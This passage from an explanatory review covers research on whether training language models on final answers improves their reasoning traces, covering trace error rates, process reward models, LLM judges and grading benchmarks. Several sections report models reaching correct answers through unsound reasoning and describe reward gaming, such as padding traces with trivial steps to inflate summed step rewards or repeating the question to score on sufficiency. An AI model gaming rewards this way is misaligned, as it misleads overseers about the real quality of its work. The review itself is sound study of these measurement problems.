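| Unsound, wrong answer | 56% | 15.4% |

Accuracy doubles from 42% to 84%, and the share of sound traces rises from 20% to about 37%, as the theorem predicts. The trace error rate stays at 57%. Wen and colleagues expect β, the share of unsound traces that reach the correct answer, to fall during training, but it rises from 30% to 76% because training mainly removes unsound traces that end in wrong answers.

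Real training can do better than this, because a trick like cancelling digits fails on most of the other problems a model trains on. But it can also do worse, since Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a model may have picked up faulty reasoning habits in pretraining that happen to give right answers, and outcome rewards could then reinforce them. We can only learn how training affects the trace error rate in practice by measuring it.

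### Counting only sound solutions

Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained on final answers with a variant of GRPO called DAPO. They drew up to 1,024 solutions per problem on five mathematics benchmarks. An 8-billion-parameter judge, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, read each trace three times, looking for wrong calculations, faulty logic, misused concepts and missing steps. If G samples include C with the right answer, and D of those also have a correct trace, then

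pass@K = 1 − (G − C choose K) ÷ (G choose K)

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − (G − D choose K) ÷ (G choose K)

where "a choose b" is the number of ways to pick b items out of a. Each fraction is the chance that K samples drawn from the G contain no success.

The base model caught up with the trained model on pass@K as K grew, and sometimes overtook it. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model kept a clear lead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every K up to 1,024, and the lead was larger on the uncontaminated 2025 exam. The effect was less apparent on MATH-500 and AMC23, because the base model solved most problems with sound reasoning within a few attempts. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, which contains many physics problems with free-form answers.

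The stricter measure filters out solutions like one the base model gave to a problem about a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola and whose diagonals cross at the origin. The model assumes that the rhombus is a square, places the crossing point away from the origin, and then requires that point to lie on the hyperbola. From these false premises it derives the right answer, 480.

Wen and colleagues also tracked the share of right answers with a correct trace (1 minus the trace error rate) during a training run of their own. It began to rise within the first few steps and kept rising, on easy and hard training problems alike. This is the best evidence that outcome training can lower the trace error rate, but the improvement was slow. After 180 steps the model answered most of the easy problems correctly nearly every time, yet a substantial fraction of those solutions still contained flawed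 reasoning, which accuracy alone would not have shown.

### When the base model overtakes

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, had drawn a much less favorable conclusion from pass@k. They compared base models with versions trained by RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. In one training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

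Yue and colleagues concluded that current RLVR makes a model quicker to find solutions it could already produce, but narrows the range of problems it can solve. As evidence, they reported that the trained model's solutions had low perplexity under the base model, meaning the base model was already likely to write them, though they tested this on only two AIME problems. They also found that a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's traces beat its base model at every k, which suggests that a teacher can supply reasoning that reinforcement learning alone did not.

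Pass@k becomes a weak test of reasoning when k is large and answers are easy to guess. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that picked one at random would hit the right answer within 1,024 attempts on

1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴ ≈ 64%

of the problems. Yue and colleagues were aware of this danger and read the traces for problems that the models solved in less than 5% of attempts. The table shows how many of these problems had at least one right answer with a correct trace.

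| Problems | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| AIME 2024 | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Visual mathematics | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

(They left out a seventh AIME problem for the base model because its trace skipped steps.) The base model could therefore reason its way to most of these answers, at least occasionally. The AIME samples are far too small to rule out the lead that Wen and colleagues found, but the GSM8K result makes it unlikely that lucky guesses explain the whole pattern. The programming results, where the base model also overtook the trained one, make it unlikely too, because guessing would almost never produce a program that passes a set of tests.

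### Two measures of reach

Pass@k and CoT-Pass@K can differ widely on the same problem. Suppose a base model reaches the right answer in 1% of its samples, but by sound reasoning in only 0.1%. With 1,024 samples, its pass@k is almost 100% and its CoT-Pass@K is about 64%. If a trained model solves the problem soundly half the time, it scores almost 100% on both metrics, so the two models differ by about 36 points on CoT-Pass@K but hardly at all on pass@k.

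That gap would also vanish with 10,000 samples. A lasting lead in CoT-Pass@K up to 1,024 samples shows that sound solutions are rare in the base model, but they may still exist there. Wen and colleagues' results are thus compatible with a weaker version of the earlier claim, that outcome training mostly makes existing sound reasoning more frequent.

Their lead also depends on the judge. The same model gives all three verdicts on a trace, so a systematic mistake is likely to recur in all three. The judge's instructions list missing steps as errors, so some of the trained model's advantage could come from fuller explanations rather than fewer false statements. Wen and colleagues checked some of the hardest cases by hand and found the judge fairly reliable, though not infallible.

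Later studies of whether training expands the range of problems a model can solve have produced mixed results. *AceReason-Nemotron*, which Wen and colleagues cite, reported gains in pass@k up to k = 1,024. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) examined ProRL, a model trained with unusually long reinforcement learning. Of the problems ProRL solved, the base model had failed to solve 3.6% outside mathematics and only 0.7% within it. The base model still solved more problems than ProRL when both were sampled many times.

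Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, report that pass@256 on GSM8K rose from 94.5% to 96.9% while they trained a 1-billion-parameter model on final answers. They measured pass@256 on 128 problems, so the rise amounts to three more problems solved. Their first checkpoint was 200 steps into training, so the comparison leaves out any earlier gain or loss.

The researchers also planted arithmetic mistakes in the model's solutions and trained simple classifiers to detect them from the network's activations. For the main type of mistake, the classifiers scored between 0.80 and 0.84 at all 13 checkpoints, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But activations at the final answer changed enough for a classifier to tell early checkpoints from late ones. Training on answers seems to have changed how this small model answers more than how it represents errors. The result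 covers one model and one kind of arithmetic.

Disputes about pass@k concern what a model could do with many attempts. The trace error rate at one attempt matters more to someone reading a single solution, and a model can lower it without solving any new problems.

### Fewer errors in the traces

*Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025) also found fewer errors after outcome training. It compared RLVR with supervised fine-tuning on written reasoning chains, using models with 7 billion parameters. A judge model, o4-mini, rated RLVR as generally better at reducing mistakes in deriving probabilities, copying numbers and doing arithmetic. In 2022, however, Uesato and colleagues found that the model trained on worked solutions had sounder traces. Which method gives better traces evidently depends on the task, the models and the quality of the written solutions.

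In *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K with GRPO. They used GPT-4o to check the traces for false premises, misapplied rules, arithmetic mistakes and badly formatted answers, and counted a trace as coherent if it found none. They caution that a coherent trace may not be valid, because a solution can have no detected errors and still be an incomplete argument.

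They report the largest gains on problems that only the trained model solved, where coherence rose from 0% to about 85%. But their measure counts a trace as coherent only if its answer is right. The base model got all these problems wrong, so its 0% follows from the definition and doesn't measure its reasoning. It is more useful to compare the trained model's own traces, where coherence was as high as 96% on problems the base model had also solved, against about 85% on newly solved ones. If those figures are accurate, the trained model reasons less soundly on the problems it newly solves than on those the base model could already solve.

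The figures may not be accurate, though. GPT-4o's labels matched human labels on only 57.8% of a test set in which half the traces had no error. A judge that always answered "no error" would have matched them on 50%.

### Is the trace doing any work?

A trace can be free of errors and still have no influence on the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measure this influence by cutting the trace short. After each token, they force the model to answer and record the probability of its original answer. Causal importance of reasoning (CIR) is the average difference between these probabilities and the one after the full trace:

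CIR = (1 ÷ T) × Σ JS(pₖ, p_T), summed over k = 1 to T

Here T is the number of tokens in the trace, pₖ is the probability of the answer after the first k tokens, and p_T is its probability after the full trace. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If a model is 90% sure of its answer throughout the trace, its CIR is 0. If it is 10% sure for the first half of the trace and 90% sure for the second half, its CIR is about 0.18 (with natural logarithms).

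Their other measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), concerns what an outside reader could get from the trace. They delete the model's answer from the trace and ask a verifier model, GPT-4o-mini, to work out the answer twice, once with the question and once without it:

SR = 1 if ŷ(question, trace) = ŷ(trace), and 0 otherwise

where ŷ is the verifier's answer. A trace that says only "apply each operation in turn" leaves a reader without the question unable to continue, so it will usually score 0.

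Neither measure tests whether the steps are correct. A model that can do an easy sum without a trace may still write a flawless one, with a CIR of 0, and a false step can strongly influence the answer. A trace can also score well on sufficiency with steps missing, since the verifier may fill them in. The two measures are relevant to a different use of traces, which is finding out how a model arrived at its answer. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) studies that question differently, by adding a cue to the prompt that sways the answer and checking whether the trace mentions the cue's influence.

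Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on final answers in 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles that a program can grade. Causal importance fell in 19 tasks and sufficiency in 17, about what coin flips would give. In 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1. Outcome training therefore can't be relied on to improve traces, though these results don't show that it usually harms them.

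Across 40 tasks, gains in accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.57 with gains in sufficiency, but only 0.17 with gains in causal importance. The second correlation is not statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval is roughly −0.15 to 0.46, so a moderate link remains possible. Sufficiency and causal importance both rose reliably only in tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points, and few comparisons between training methods involve gains that large.

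The starting point also mattered. Tasks where the untrained model already wrote sufficient traces tended to have sufficient traces after training (a rank correlation of 0.62), and the same pattern held more weakly for causal importance (0.40). In geometry, training led the model to write out slopes, line equations and the final intersection. In a task about rotating, mirroring and cropping matrices, accuracy improved but the traces shrank to general plans that never showed an intermediate matrix.

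### Learning the task without reasoning

Yu and colleagues suspected that a model could get better at the task while its reasoning got worse because many of the puzzles didn't require written reasoning. To test this, they trained a second set of models with the same reward and settings, but with a prompt that made them answer immediately after the question.

In tasks where both CIR and SR ended below 0.15, the models trained to reason finished 5.3 points less accurate on average than those trained to answer directly. In tasks where at least one of the measures ended higher, reasoning gave an advantage of 18 points. The models did become more accurate on the low-scoring tasks, but they did so by learning to produce the answer directly, and someone reading only a benchmark table would take the gains as evidence of better reasoning.

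Reasoning traces that the model doesn't rely on may be less common in long mathematics problems than in these puzzles, because a model can rarely solve such problems in one step. Even so, the chess experiments by Kim and colleagues support the puzzle result, since the model trained only on its moves relied much less on its written analysis.

Yu and colleagues tried two remedies. They took eight tasks with CIR and SR close to zero and first fine-tuned the model on reasoning traces from a stronger model, o3-mini, leaving out the final answers. Then they trained it on outcomes as before. The approximate scores at the end of training were:

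| Traces used for fine-tuning | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy also rose, from about 0.3 without fine-tuning to between 0.5 and 0.63 with the larger sets. As few as two examples made a visible difference, which suggests that the model could already write useful traces but its earlier training hadn't encouraged it to. The examples also showed o3-mini's methods for solving the tasks, so the experiment can't separate the effect of writing out steps from the effect of learning those methods. The result agrees with that of Uesato and colleagues, who found that outcome training did little harm to a model that had already learned from worked solutions.

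For the other remedy, which needs no teacher, Yu and colleagues added CIR or SR to the outcome reward, with equal weight. As in the chess experiments, accuracy stayed about the same as with the outcome reward alone, while the traces improved. Rewarding either measure generally raised the other too. Because a model could score well on sufficiency by repeating the question in its trace, they also deleted paraphrases of the question from the traces and found that the gains persisted. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) likewise concludes that training can route the information behind an answer through the trace.

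### Right answers that teach nothing

Models fail to learn some problems through outcome training even when they occasionally get them right. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, studied training problems that a model initially solved less than 10% of the time. They call one of these problems unlearnable if the model produced some right answers to it during training but still solved it less than 10% of the time at the end.

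| Result of training | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 25.6% | 14.2% | 31.6% |
| Unlearnable | 30.2% | 16.7% | 21.9% |
| No right answer during training | 23.5% | 47.2% | 37.7% |

The percentages are shares of the initially hard problems. They don't add up to 100 because Chen and colleagues trained each model three times and counted a problem as learned or unlearnable only if all three runs agreed.

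GPT-5-mini rated the reasoning in correct solutions from 0 to 5. For the smallest model, ratings were clearly lower on the unlearnable problems before training, and the gap widened during training. One problem is to find the volume of a region in which no coordinate can be negative. The model describes the region as a flat square, gives two of its corners negative coordinates, calculates an area of 256, and multiplies by an unexplained 1/8 to get the correct answer, 32.

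A shortage of rewarded examples doesn't explain the failure. In one test, Chen and colleagues made sure that every group of eight solutions contained exactly one right answer, reusing earlier ones if necessary. That answer had an advantage of √7, or about 2.65, so it was strongly reinforced each time. The model still didn't learn the problems classed as unlearnable. Relaxing GRPO's limits on updates didn't help, and neither did adding similar problems or simpler subproblems.

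Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to how the model represents these problems internally. They calculated how each problem's correct solutions would change the model's parameters and found that the changes for unlearnable problems had little in common with those for other problems. What the model learns from other problems therefore doesn't carry over to the unlearnable ones. This fits with the poor reasoning in the traces, because reinforcing mistakes that happen to lead to the right answer teaches a model nothing it can reuse.

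The finding shows a gap in the argument from average rewards. Sound traces may earn more on average, but training can reinforce them only if they appear among the samples. When nearly all the right answers to a problem come from bad reasoning, the model has little sound reasoning to learn from.

It also gives some reason to trust accuracy. The lucky solutions never became frequent, so they added little to the model's score. On the hard problems the model did learn, the ratings of its reasoning improved substantially early in training. Accuracy and reasoning quality thus moved together on both kinds of problem, at least in mathematics and as rated by one judge model. Accuracy is more likely to mislead on a test that allows many attempts, since a few lucky solutions are then enough to count a problem as solved.

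### Asking for the proof

When a problem requires a proof, a lucky answer earns little credit. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) had eleven reasoning models attempt each of the six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) four times. Two experts graded each solution out of 7, with partial credit for significant progress. The maximum score across the six problems was 42.

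| Model | Average score | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 12.6 | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 25% |
| o3 | 9.1 | 22% |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (original version) | 2.0 | 5% |
| Six other models | 0.9 to 2.0 | 2–5% |

At the time, leading models matched top human competitors in contests that grade only numerical answers, and Petrov and colleagues describe the AIME as close to saturated. Students qualify for the USAMO through the AIME, and the USAMO problems are harder, so a low USAMO score may mean that a model couldn't find a solution at all. The gap between scores on the two contests therefore doesn't measure how often a model's reasoning contains errors.

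The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem, so the solutions themselves are better evidence. The most common fault was flawed logic, including unjustified steps and crucial claims that a model dismissed as trivial. The calculations were mostly correct, so checking only the arithmetic, as the step rewards that Kim and colleagues used for GSM8K do, would have missed most of the faults the experts found.

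Petrov and colleagues link two of the faults to training on final answers. Models often checked a pattern in a few small cases and asserted that it held in general. This is a good way to find a numerical answer, and a correct answer receives the full outcome reward, but it doesn't prove that the pattern holds. Many models also boxed a final answer when the problem didn't call for one, a habit they had probably learned from rewards that depended on a boxed answer.

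Problem 5 asks for all values of k that satisfy a certain condition. One model, QwQ, correctly deduced that every even number works, but boxed only the number 2. This attempt would have failed a check against an answer key, but it would have passed if QwQ had boxed "all even numbers". The correct box would not have changed the experts' scores, which averaged 0.0 points for QwQ's attempts at this problem because the proof was missing.

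These scores date from spring 2025 and don't measure current models. DeepSeek-R1 rose from 2.0 points in its original version to 12.6 in its May update. Some of that rise may be due to contamination, since the update came out after the problems and solutions were public. The graders also knew which model they were reading, which may have influenced their scores. Automatic grading wasn't a reliable alternative, since two of the three models that Petrov and colleagues tried as graders inflated scores by a factor of up to 22. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, describe remarkable progress in competition mathematics since then, but report that checking proofs still relies mainly on experts, whose time is too expensive for large-scale testing.

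## How reliable are measures of reasoning quality, and what happens when they are rewarded?

No measure of reasoning quality is as easy to apply and as repeatable as checking a final answer. Experts often disagree about where a reasoning trace goes wrong, and automatic graders miss many faults in solutions with correct answers. When training rewards a measure of reasoning quality, a model can learn to raise its score without reasoning better.

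### Human annotation

A human annotator receives a problem and a trace, usually with a reference solution, and either marks the first wrong step or accepts the whole trace. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used this procedure in *ProcessBench* to build a test for automatic graders. Twelve open models solved problems from GSM8K, MATH and two harder sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, and annotators checked the solutions for wrong calculations, invalid deductions, misapplied concepts and missing justifications. They stopped at the first error because the steps after it are hard to judge. For example, if a solver gets x = 2 instead of 3, later algebra that correctly uses the wrong value is neither clearly right nor clearly wrong.

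Zheng and colleagues' annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics but hesitated over olympiad problems until they received reference solutions. Three people read each solution, and up to two more joined if the first three disagreed. About 30% of the solutions never got three matching verdicts and were dropped. The remaining 3,400 took about 11,900 readings. Even among these, the first three annotators agreed on only 47.8% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions, compared with 80.1% of the sound ones. The wide rater ranges in Uesato and colleagues' study were therefore not unique to it. Dropping disputed solutions also makes the test easier than real grading, where someone has to decide the disputed cases.

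Among solutions that reached the right answer, 3.5% contained a wrong step on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. These rates are old, since the models date from 2024 or earlier, but the steep rise means that a low error rate on easy problems is weak evidence of a low rate on harder ones.

Outside mathematics, annotation can be slower still. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) contains five datasets of expert-checked solutions in fields including medicine, science, law and programming. For one dataset, two clinicians reviewed GPT-4's answers to each of 319 medical exam questions, each spending a median of 29 minutes per question, or roughly 300 hours in total. On 97 questions neither clinician chose the official answer, so the main results exclude those questions. For another dataset, two reviewers checked 2,383 sentences from arguments about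 surgery. At least one reviewer objected to 1,077 of them, but in 479 of those cases the other saw nothing wrong.

Annotators' expectations may also influence their judgments. Partway through the medical study, Recchia and colleagues told the clinicians that the model did poorly on such questions. The clinician who reviewed the whole set agreed with the model 69.1% of the time before this and 57.6% afterwards. The other clinicians' agreement hardly changed, and the questions before and after were different, so this is weak evidence. It is still a good reason not to tell annotators which training method produced a trace.

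### Language models as judges

A language model can do the same job from a prompt that contains the problem and the numbered steps. It returns the number of the first wrong step, or a verdict that there is none, and usually an explanation. This costs far less than an expert's time. ProcessBench scores such graders by

F1 = 2ab ÷ (a + b)

where a is the share of flawed traces for which the grader names the right step and b is the share of sound traces that it passes. The formula punishes one-sided graders. One reward model passed 95.0% of the sound Omni-MATH traces but located only 4.0% of the errors. Its F1 is 7.7, although the ordinary average of the two figures is 49.5.

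The table combines results from Zheng and colleagues with results from *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), which appeared a month later. Both teams work on the Qwen models at Alibaba.

| Grader | Type | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | PRM | 47.9 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | PRM | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
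| GPT-4o | Prompted judge | 79.2 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Prompted judge | 88.0 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | PRM | 82.4 | 66.3 | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | PRM | 87.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
| o1-mini | Prompted judge | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

In December 2024 the best PRM tested scored 56.5, and Zheng and colleagues concluded that PRMs usually do worse than good prompted judges. The two new Qwen PRMs beat that score in January 2025, and GPT-4o's as well, but not o1-mini's 87.9. Progress among specialized PRMs then seems to have slowed, since Qwen2.5-Math-PRM still has the best overall result in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), which compares it with several newer ones. But o1-mini is a small model from 2024, so today's prompted judges could score higher than it did. Experts outperformed all the models in *FindTheFlaws* on some tasks, but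 the newest of those models is from February 2025, so this may no longer be true.

F1 can understate how useful a judge is. A judge that correctly rejects a trace but blames the neighbouring step gets no credit, although it would have counted the trace correctly in a trace error rate. What matters for that rate is how many faulty traces the judge catches (c) and how many sound ones it wrongly rejects (f). If the true rate is t, then

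measured rate = t × c + (1 − t) × f

Suppose two models have true trace error rates of 4% and 20%, and a judge catches 60% of faulty traces and rejects 10% of sound ones. The measured error rates are then 12% and 20%, so a real gap of 16 points appears as 8. A mediocre judge can therefore hide part of a difference between training methods. It can also create a false difference if it is more lenient towards one method's writing style.

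### Lucky guesses are harder to catch

Accuracy hides faulty reasoning only in traces with right answers, and graders do worst on these traces. *PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 2,530 solutions to college-level problems in mathematics, science and engineering. In one example, a solver who is asked for the area of a circle of radius 2 uses the circumference formula, 2πr, and still gets the right answer, 4π.

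A judge model, GPT-OSS-120B, first assessed each solution eight times, and only solutions that received differing verdicts were kept. Eighteen experts then labelled both the final answer and the whole solution. A solution counts as valid only if its answer is right and its reasoning leads to that answer. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each grader agreed with the experts.

| Grader | Final answer | Whole solution | Lucky guesses rejected |
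|---|---|---|---|
| CompassVerifier-32B | 88.7 | 73.3 | 4.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.8 | 77.3 | 29.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 90.0 | 81.6 | 45.9 |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 90.2 | 88.1 | not reported |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (thinking) | 91.5 | 88.6 | not reported |

GPT-OSS-120B was the best of the eight graders with a reported score on lucky guesses, yet it accepted more than half of them. Its 81.6% on whole solutions obscures this because most of the cases aren't lucky guesses. The filter put this model at a particular disadvantage, since it kept only cases the model had already found difficult. CompassVerifier was designed to compare final answers, so its 4.7% on lucky guesses is unsurprising, but a laboratory that used it to judge reasoning would miss nearly all of them.

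Wang, Guo and colleagues also report that 16.98% of responses were lucky guesses, and present this as a sign of how common they are. The rate probably doesn't apply to ordinary model output, because it seems to describe the benchmark after the easy cases were removed. All eight scores in the last column of their full results correspond to whole numbers out of 429, which is 17.0% of 2,530.

### Why best-of-N misjudges a PRM

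A process reward model (PRM), which scores each step of a trace, takes little compute to run once trained. Before ProcessBench, researchers mostly evaluated PRMs by best-of-N accuracy, which depends only on whether the solution the PRM picks has the right final answer. Zhang and colleagues found that this metric can give a PRM a higher score for overlooking mistakes.

Suppose that on 10 of 100 problems, every sampled solution contains a wrong step, but half still reach the right answer. A perfect process reward model (PRM) gives all of these solutions low scores, so the one it selects has the right answer about half the time. A PRM that ignores the faulty steps and scores only the answer could select a solution with the right answer every time. If the two PRMs do equally well on the other 90 problems, the second one's accuracy is about five points higher, even though it is worse at judging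 reasoning.

The Qwen team observed a similar result. They trained three PRMs that differed mainly in the source of the step labels, and had each one choose among eight solutions to each problem in seven benchmarks. The table also includes two larger reward models.

| Reward model | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| PRM, labels from sampled continuations | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| PRM, labels from a language-model judge | 65.3 | 46.5 |
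| PRM, human labels | 64.9 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B (an ORM) | 68.9 | 38.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 69.3 | 78.3 |

The PRMs in the first three rows rank in opposite orders on the two measures. Their best-of-8 accuracies differ only slightly, and all three did worse than a majority vote (66.2%). The reversal doesn't always hold, since a fourth PRM, trained on the original *Math-Shepherd* labels, did poorly on both measures. The last two rows are more striking because an ORM and a PRM only 0.4 points apart on best-of-8 differ by 39 points at finding errors.

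Zhang and colleagues also tested PRMs on the 521 ProcessBench traces that contain a wrong step but reach the right answer. Averaged over the four sets, every PRM from other developers located fewer than half of the errors, and their own 72-billion-parameter PRM located 58.1%. That average gives a quarter of the weight to seven GSM8K traces. When all 521 traces are weighted equally, their PRM located about 66% of the errors.

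In practice, some process reward models (PRMs) acted as answer checkers. When step scores are combined by taking their product or minimum, the lowest-scored step has the most influence. For four of the PRMs, in over 40% of solutions that step was the last one, which usually contains the final answer. Uesato and colleagues had found the opposite in an outcome reward model, which learned to check steps even though its training labels covered only final answers.

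The source of the labels helps explain this. Labels from sampled continuations, like those in *Math-Shepherd*, can mark a wrong step as correct if a model can recover from it. To improve them, the Qwen team kept only solutions where these labels and a language-model judge agreed on the location of the error. This left about 40% of the data, and a PRM trained on it did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all of the judge's labels.

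### Benchmarks beyond the first error

*PRMBench* (2025) tests graders on faults that ProcessBench doesn't separate. Its tests roughly cover simplicity (whether steps are necessary), soundness (whether they are correct) and sensitivity (whether the grader detects traps such as a missing condition). *GPRM* (2026) notes that a grader must find every wrong step in PRMBench, not just the first. According to *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, a language model planted the errors and human annotators verified them. Planted errors take less work to collect than the mistakes models make on their own, but they may be easier or harder to spot.

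*LSR-Ben* (2026) covers logic and science and records the type of each error and the reason for it. *AudioProcessBench* (2026) extends the idea to questions about sound recordings, where a model may reason correctly from a noise it only imagined. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) covers agents that use tools. On that benchmark, step accuracy and final accuracy generally rose together, but some models with similar final accuracy differed markedly in step accuracy.

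Steps that look correct individually can still contradict each other, and Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) argue in *From &lt;Answer&gt; to &lt;Think&gt;* that PRMs miss these contradictions. The paper's method scores whole traces on the model's confidence, relevance to the question and sources, and coherence. Confidence alone was a poor guide, since choosing the trace in which Llama-3.1-8B was most confident gave a right answer 65.4% of the time, compared with 67.2% for a random choice.

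### Where did the error begin?

A grader that reads from top to bottom may blame the wrong step, because a mistake can look plausible until its consequences appear. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) proposes a method for tracing such a mistake back to its source. A language model first checks whether each step is supported by the problem and the earlier steps, and whether it supports the next step. If a step is supported but doesn't support the next one, the method splits that part of the trace into smaller pieces and checks again. It then lists up to five possible sources of the error, rewrites each one, and tests whether the rewrite removes the inconsistency.

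They compared this with a method that only checks forwards, using 400 GSM8K traces from ProcessBench. With Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, the new method located 76.8% of the errors, compared with 71.0% for the forward method, but it passed only 90.7% of the sound traces, compared with 97.4%. With a smaller Qwen model, it located no more errors than the forward method. Its best result, with DeepSeek-V3.2, corresponds to an F1 of about 87, below the 93.2 that o1-mini reached on the same traces in 2024 from a single prompt. On short arithmetic problems, a stronger judge apparently helps more than a more elaborate procedure.

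The method is more useful where errors stay hidden longer. On an artificial arithmetic task with eight levels, it scored 56.5% against 46.6% for the forward method, although it was slightly worse with two levels. On 450 medical traces, the smaller Qwen model located 40.0% of the errors with this method and 27.6% with the forward method, but it also wrongly rejected more sound traces (29% against 18%). Neither result would be good enough to measure a small difference between two medical models.

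### Checks by program and by proof

A program can check claims in a reasoning trace if the trace states them in a form the program can extract. It marks each claim, gives the same marks on every run, and takes very little compute. Most of the effort goes into finding a task with computable facts and teaching the model to write in a fixed format, which Kim and colleagues were able to do for chess and arithmetic. Such checks miss any fault in the logic that connects the claims, and they can confuse an omitted claim with a false one.

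Even rule-based checks of the final answer can be unreliable. The program Math-Verify agreed with experts on only 67.7% of the answers in *PRIME*, even when a language model extracted them. Wang, Guo and colleagues show it rejecting "4pi" because the answer key has "4π".

Formal proof gives the strongest guarantee that an argument is valid. A person or a model writes the statement and its proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program accepts the proof only if every inference follows from the rules. A fluent but invalid argument is therefore rejected. Translation into the formal language takes the most effort, since it requires a specialist or a capable model, and it may lose some of the original meaning. The program doesn't check whether the formal statement means the same as the original problem.

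A formal proof that an answer is correct does not show that the reasoning trace behind it is sound. Lean can confirm that 16/64 = 1/4 even if a pupil got there by cancelling the 6s. To expose the mistake, someone would have to formalize the pupil's rule, that (10a + b) ÷ (10b + c) = a ÷ c for any nonzero digits a, b and c. Lean could never accept a proof of this rule, because 26/64 does not equal 2/4. Many steps in ordinary reasoning, such as reading a word problem or weighing a medical symptom, have no agreed formal version.

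### The right verdict for the wrong reasons

Like the models they grade, judges can reach the right conclusion by bad reasoning. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, studied this in models that judge which of two responses is better. They took comparisons for which human experts had written their reasons, split those reasons into separate points, and had a language model match them with the judge's reasons. Their measure, rationale consistency, is the average share of the human points that the judge also made. Each of the judge's reasons can match only one human point, so one vague remark can't count several times.

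In one case, a user asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the response that the experts preferred. o3 cited the other response's missing product name and excessive length, and matched three of the experts' four points. o3-mini matched none of them; it praised the emoji and labels and relied on the response's own claim to be under 100 characters. Across the test, the two models were about equally accurate, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower.

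The best of the 19 models scored only about 0.4. A judge may have good reasons that the experts didn't mention, so this score doesn't mean that 60% of its reasons were wrong. The test also limited judges to a fixed number of reasons, typically five, while the experts could have up to seven. It covers preferences between responses, so it doesn't measure how often judges make mistakes when checking mathematics.

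In *FindTheFlaws*, by Recchia and colleagues, annotators found problems in 323 of 648 explanations in which GPT-4 had correctly judged whether a program worked. The researchers had steered the model towards a particular verdict in many of these cases, which probably made its explanations worse. Still, a judge's accuracy on right-or-wrong verdicts is weak evidence that it has found the actual fault.

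### Sums, averages and minimums

A developer who uses step scores as a reward has to combine them, and the way they are combined affects what the model learns. Suppose a PRM scores three solutions for reducing 16/64. The first is sound. The second cancels the sixes. The third also cancels the sixes, then adds four obvious remarks, such as "64 is an even number", which score 0.95 each.

| Solution | Step scores | Sum | Average | Product | Minimum |
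|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.9 |
| Cancels the sixes | 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.1 |
| Cancels the sixes, padded | 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, then four at 0.95 | 5.7 | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.1 |

The process reward model gives the bad step a low score, but summing the step scores still gives the padded solution more than twice the reward of the sound one. An average is harder to inflate, though 17 padding remarks would raise the faulty solution's score above 0.90. The minimum stays at 0.1 no matter how many remarks the language model adds.

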